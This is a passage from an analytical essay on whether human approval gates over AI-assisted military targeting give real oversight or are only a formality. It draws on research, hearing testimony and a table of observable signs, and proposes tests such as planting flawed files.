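In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made software display some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. But like Ellison, they had information of their own, because they knew what the caller had reported. Their success is good evidence for gates whose overseers have independent information, but weak evidence for the officer's gate.

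Critics argue that adding a person can make matters worse. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give faulty software undeserved legitimacy. Green would require agencies to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

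In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object that lawmakers often require human involvement without saying what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take responsibility, slow the process down, or treat the people affected with dignity. An approval step that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. A single senior officer who signs everything is easy to hold responsible, but she is a poor choice for catching errors in 240 files a day.

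Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident in a complex automated system, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation that built it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. If real overseers react the same way, an organisation can't count on a powerless approver to feel responsible, and so to take care, just because her name is on the record.

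Witnesses at the September hearing disagreed about what shows that people control an AI system. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack information, time or the ability to challenge the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

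Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argued against blaming AI for every problem. He said it can help verify intelligence and spot changes in images, and that it works within limits people set. If commanders decide beforehand that a certain number of civilian deaths is acceptable, the machine applies their decision. This partly answers Elish, because the commander who set the limit had more control than the person who approved the strike, and investigators could start with the commander.

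The dispute therefore depends partly on which human decision people have in mind. Naming the officer preserves accountability for things she could know and change, such as whether she asked for a date on the photograph, but preserves little for the score, the pace or the number of analysts. People chose those too, and naming the commander who set the pace and the minister who sent four reviewers in the record would make it harder to scapegoat the officer.

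Holding the officer accountable could still help if it gives her a reason to insist on better conditions. She might refuse to sign without a dated picture because she knows investigators will ask for it. That works only if her government backs her refusal. Otherwise it can replace her with someone more willing to sign, and the new officer will know she was removed for refusing.

### Signs of a working gate

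From outside, a working gate and a formality can look the same, because both produce signed approvals. Some differences are observable:

| What to look at | Working gate | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | They occur, and some proposals change or disappear | None occur, or the action goes ahead unchanged |
| Time per decision | Hard cases take longer | Every case takes about the same few seconds |
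| Questions | The overseer asks for evidence, and sometimes changes her mind when she gets it | Nobody asks, or the answers arrive after the deadline |
| Reasons | She can give a reason that isn't in the proposal | She repeats the proposal's wording |
| No answer | The action waits or stops | The action goes ahead |
| Results | She learns how approved actions turned out | She learns from the newspaper |

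Refusal counts can mislead, because deterrence lowers them and an overseer could refuse some proposals at random to look diligent. It is better to track what happens after each refusal. Suppose the officer refuses 40 of 1,000 strikes. The ally flies 34 of them with its own aircraft, moves four to a night when the street is empty, and cancels two. Her refusals kept her country out of 40 strikes but changed only six for the people below. If her government claims that requiring her approval protects civilians, the relevant number is six, and the government still has to find out whether any of those six strikes would have harmed someone.

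Planted proposals give more direct evidence. Her government and the ally could agree to slip 20 false files into a month's work, each with a flaw she could find from the evidence on her screen and no aircraft assigned to it. If she approves all 20, her detection rate for flaws of that kind is very probably below 14%. If she refuses five, she is doing better than guessing only if she refuses far fewer than a quarter of the sound files. This tests her attention and skill, but it can't show whether she would catch a flaw in evidence that the ally withholds. Planting only easy flaws would also make her detection rate look better than it is.

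Outside observers will usually have less information. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that information about military uses of AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers. According to Military Times, a May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had lost staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped paying for a platform that managed the data, and that a senior committee on the subject no longer met. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. An ally could ask for the same information as a condition of lending aircraft.

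The officer can run one check without analysts or clearance. She can tell the ally that she is too busy to review anything for the next hour and watch what happens to the proposals that need her aircraft. Her approval is still necessary if they wait, but the decision isn't really hers if someone phones her government to get approval from a more compliant official.
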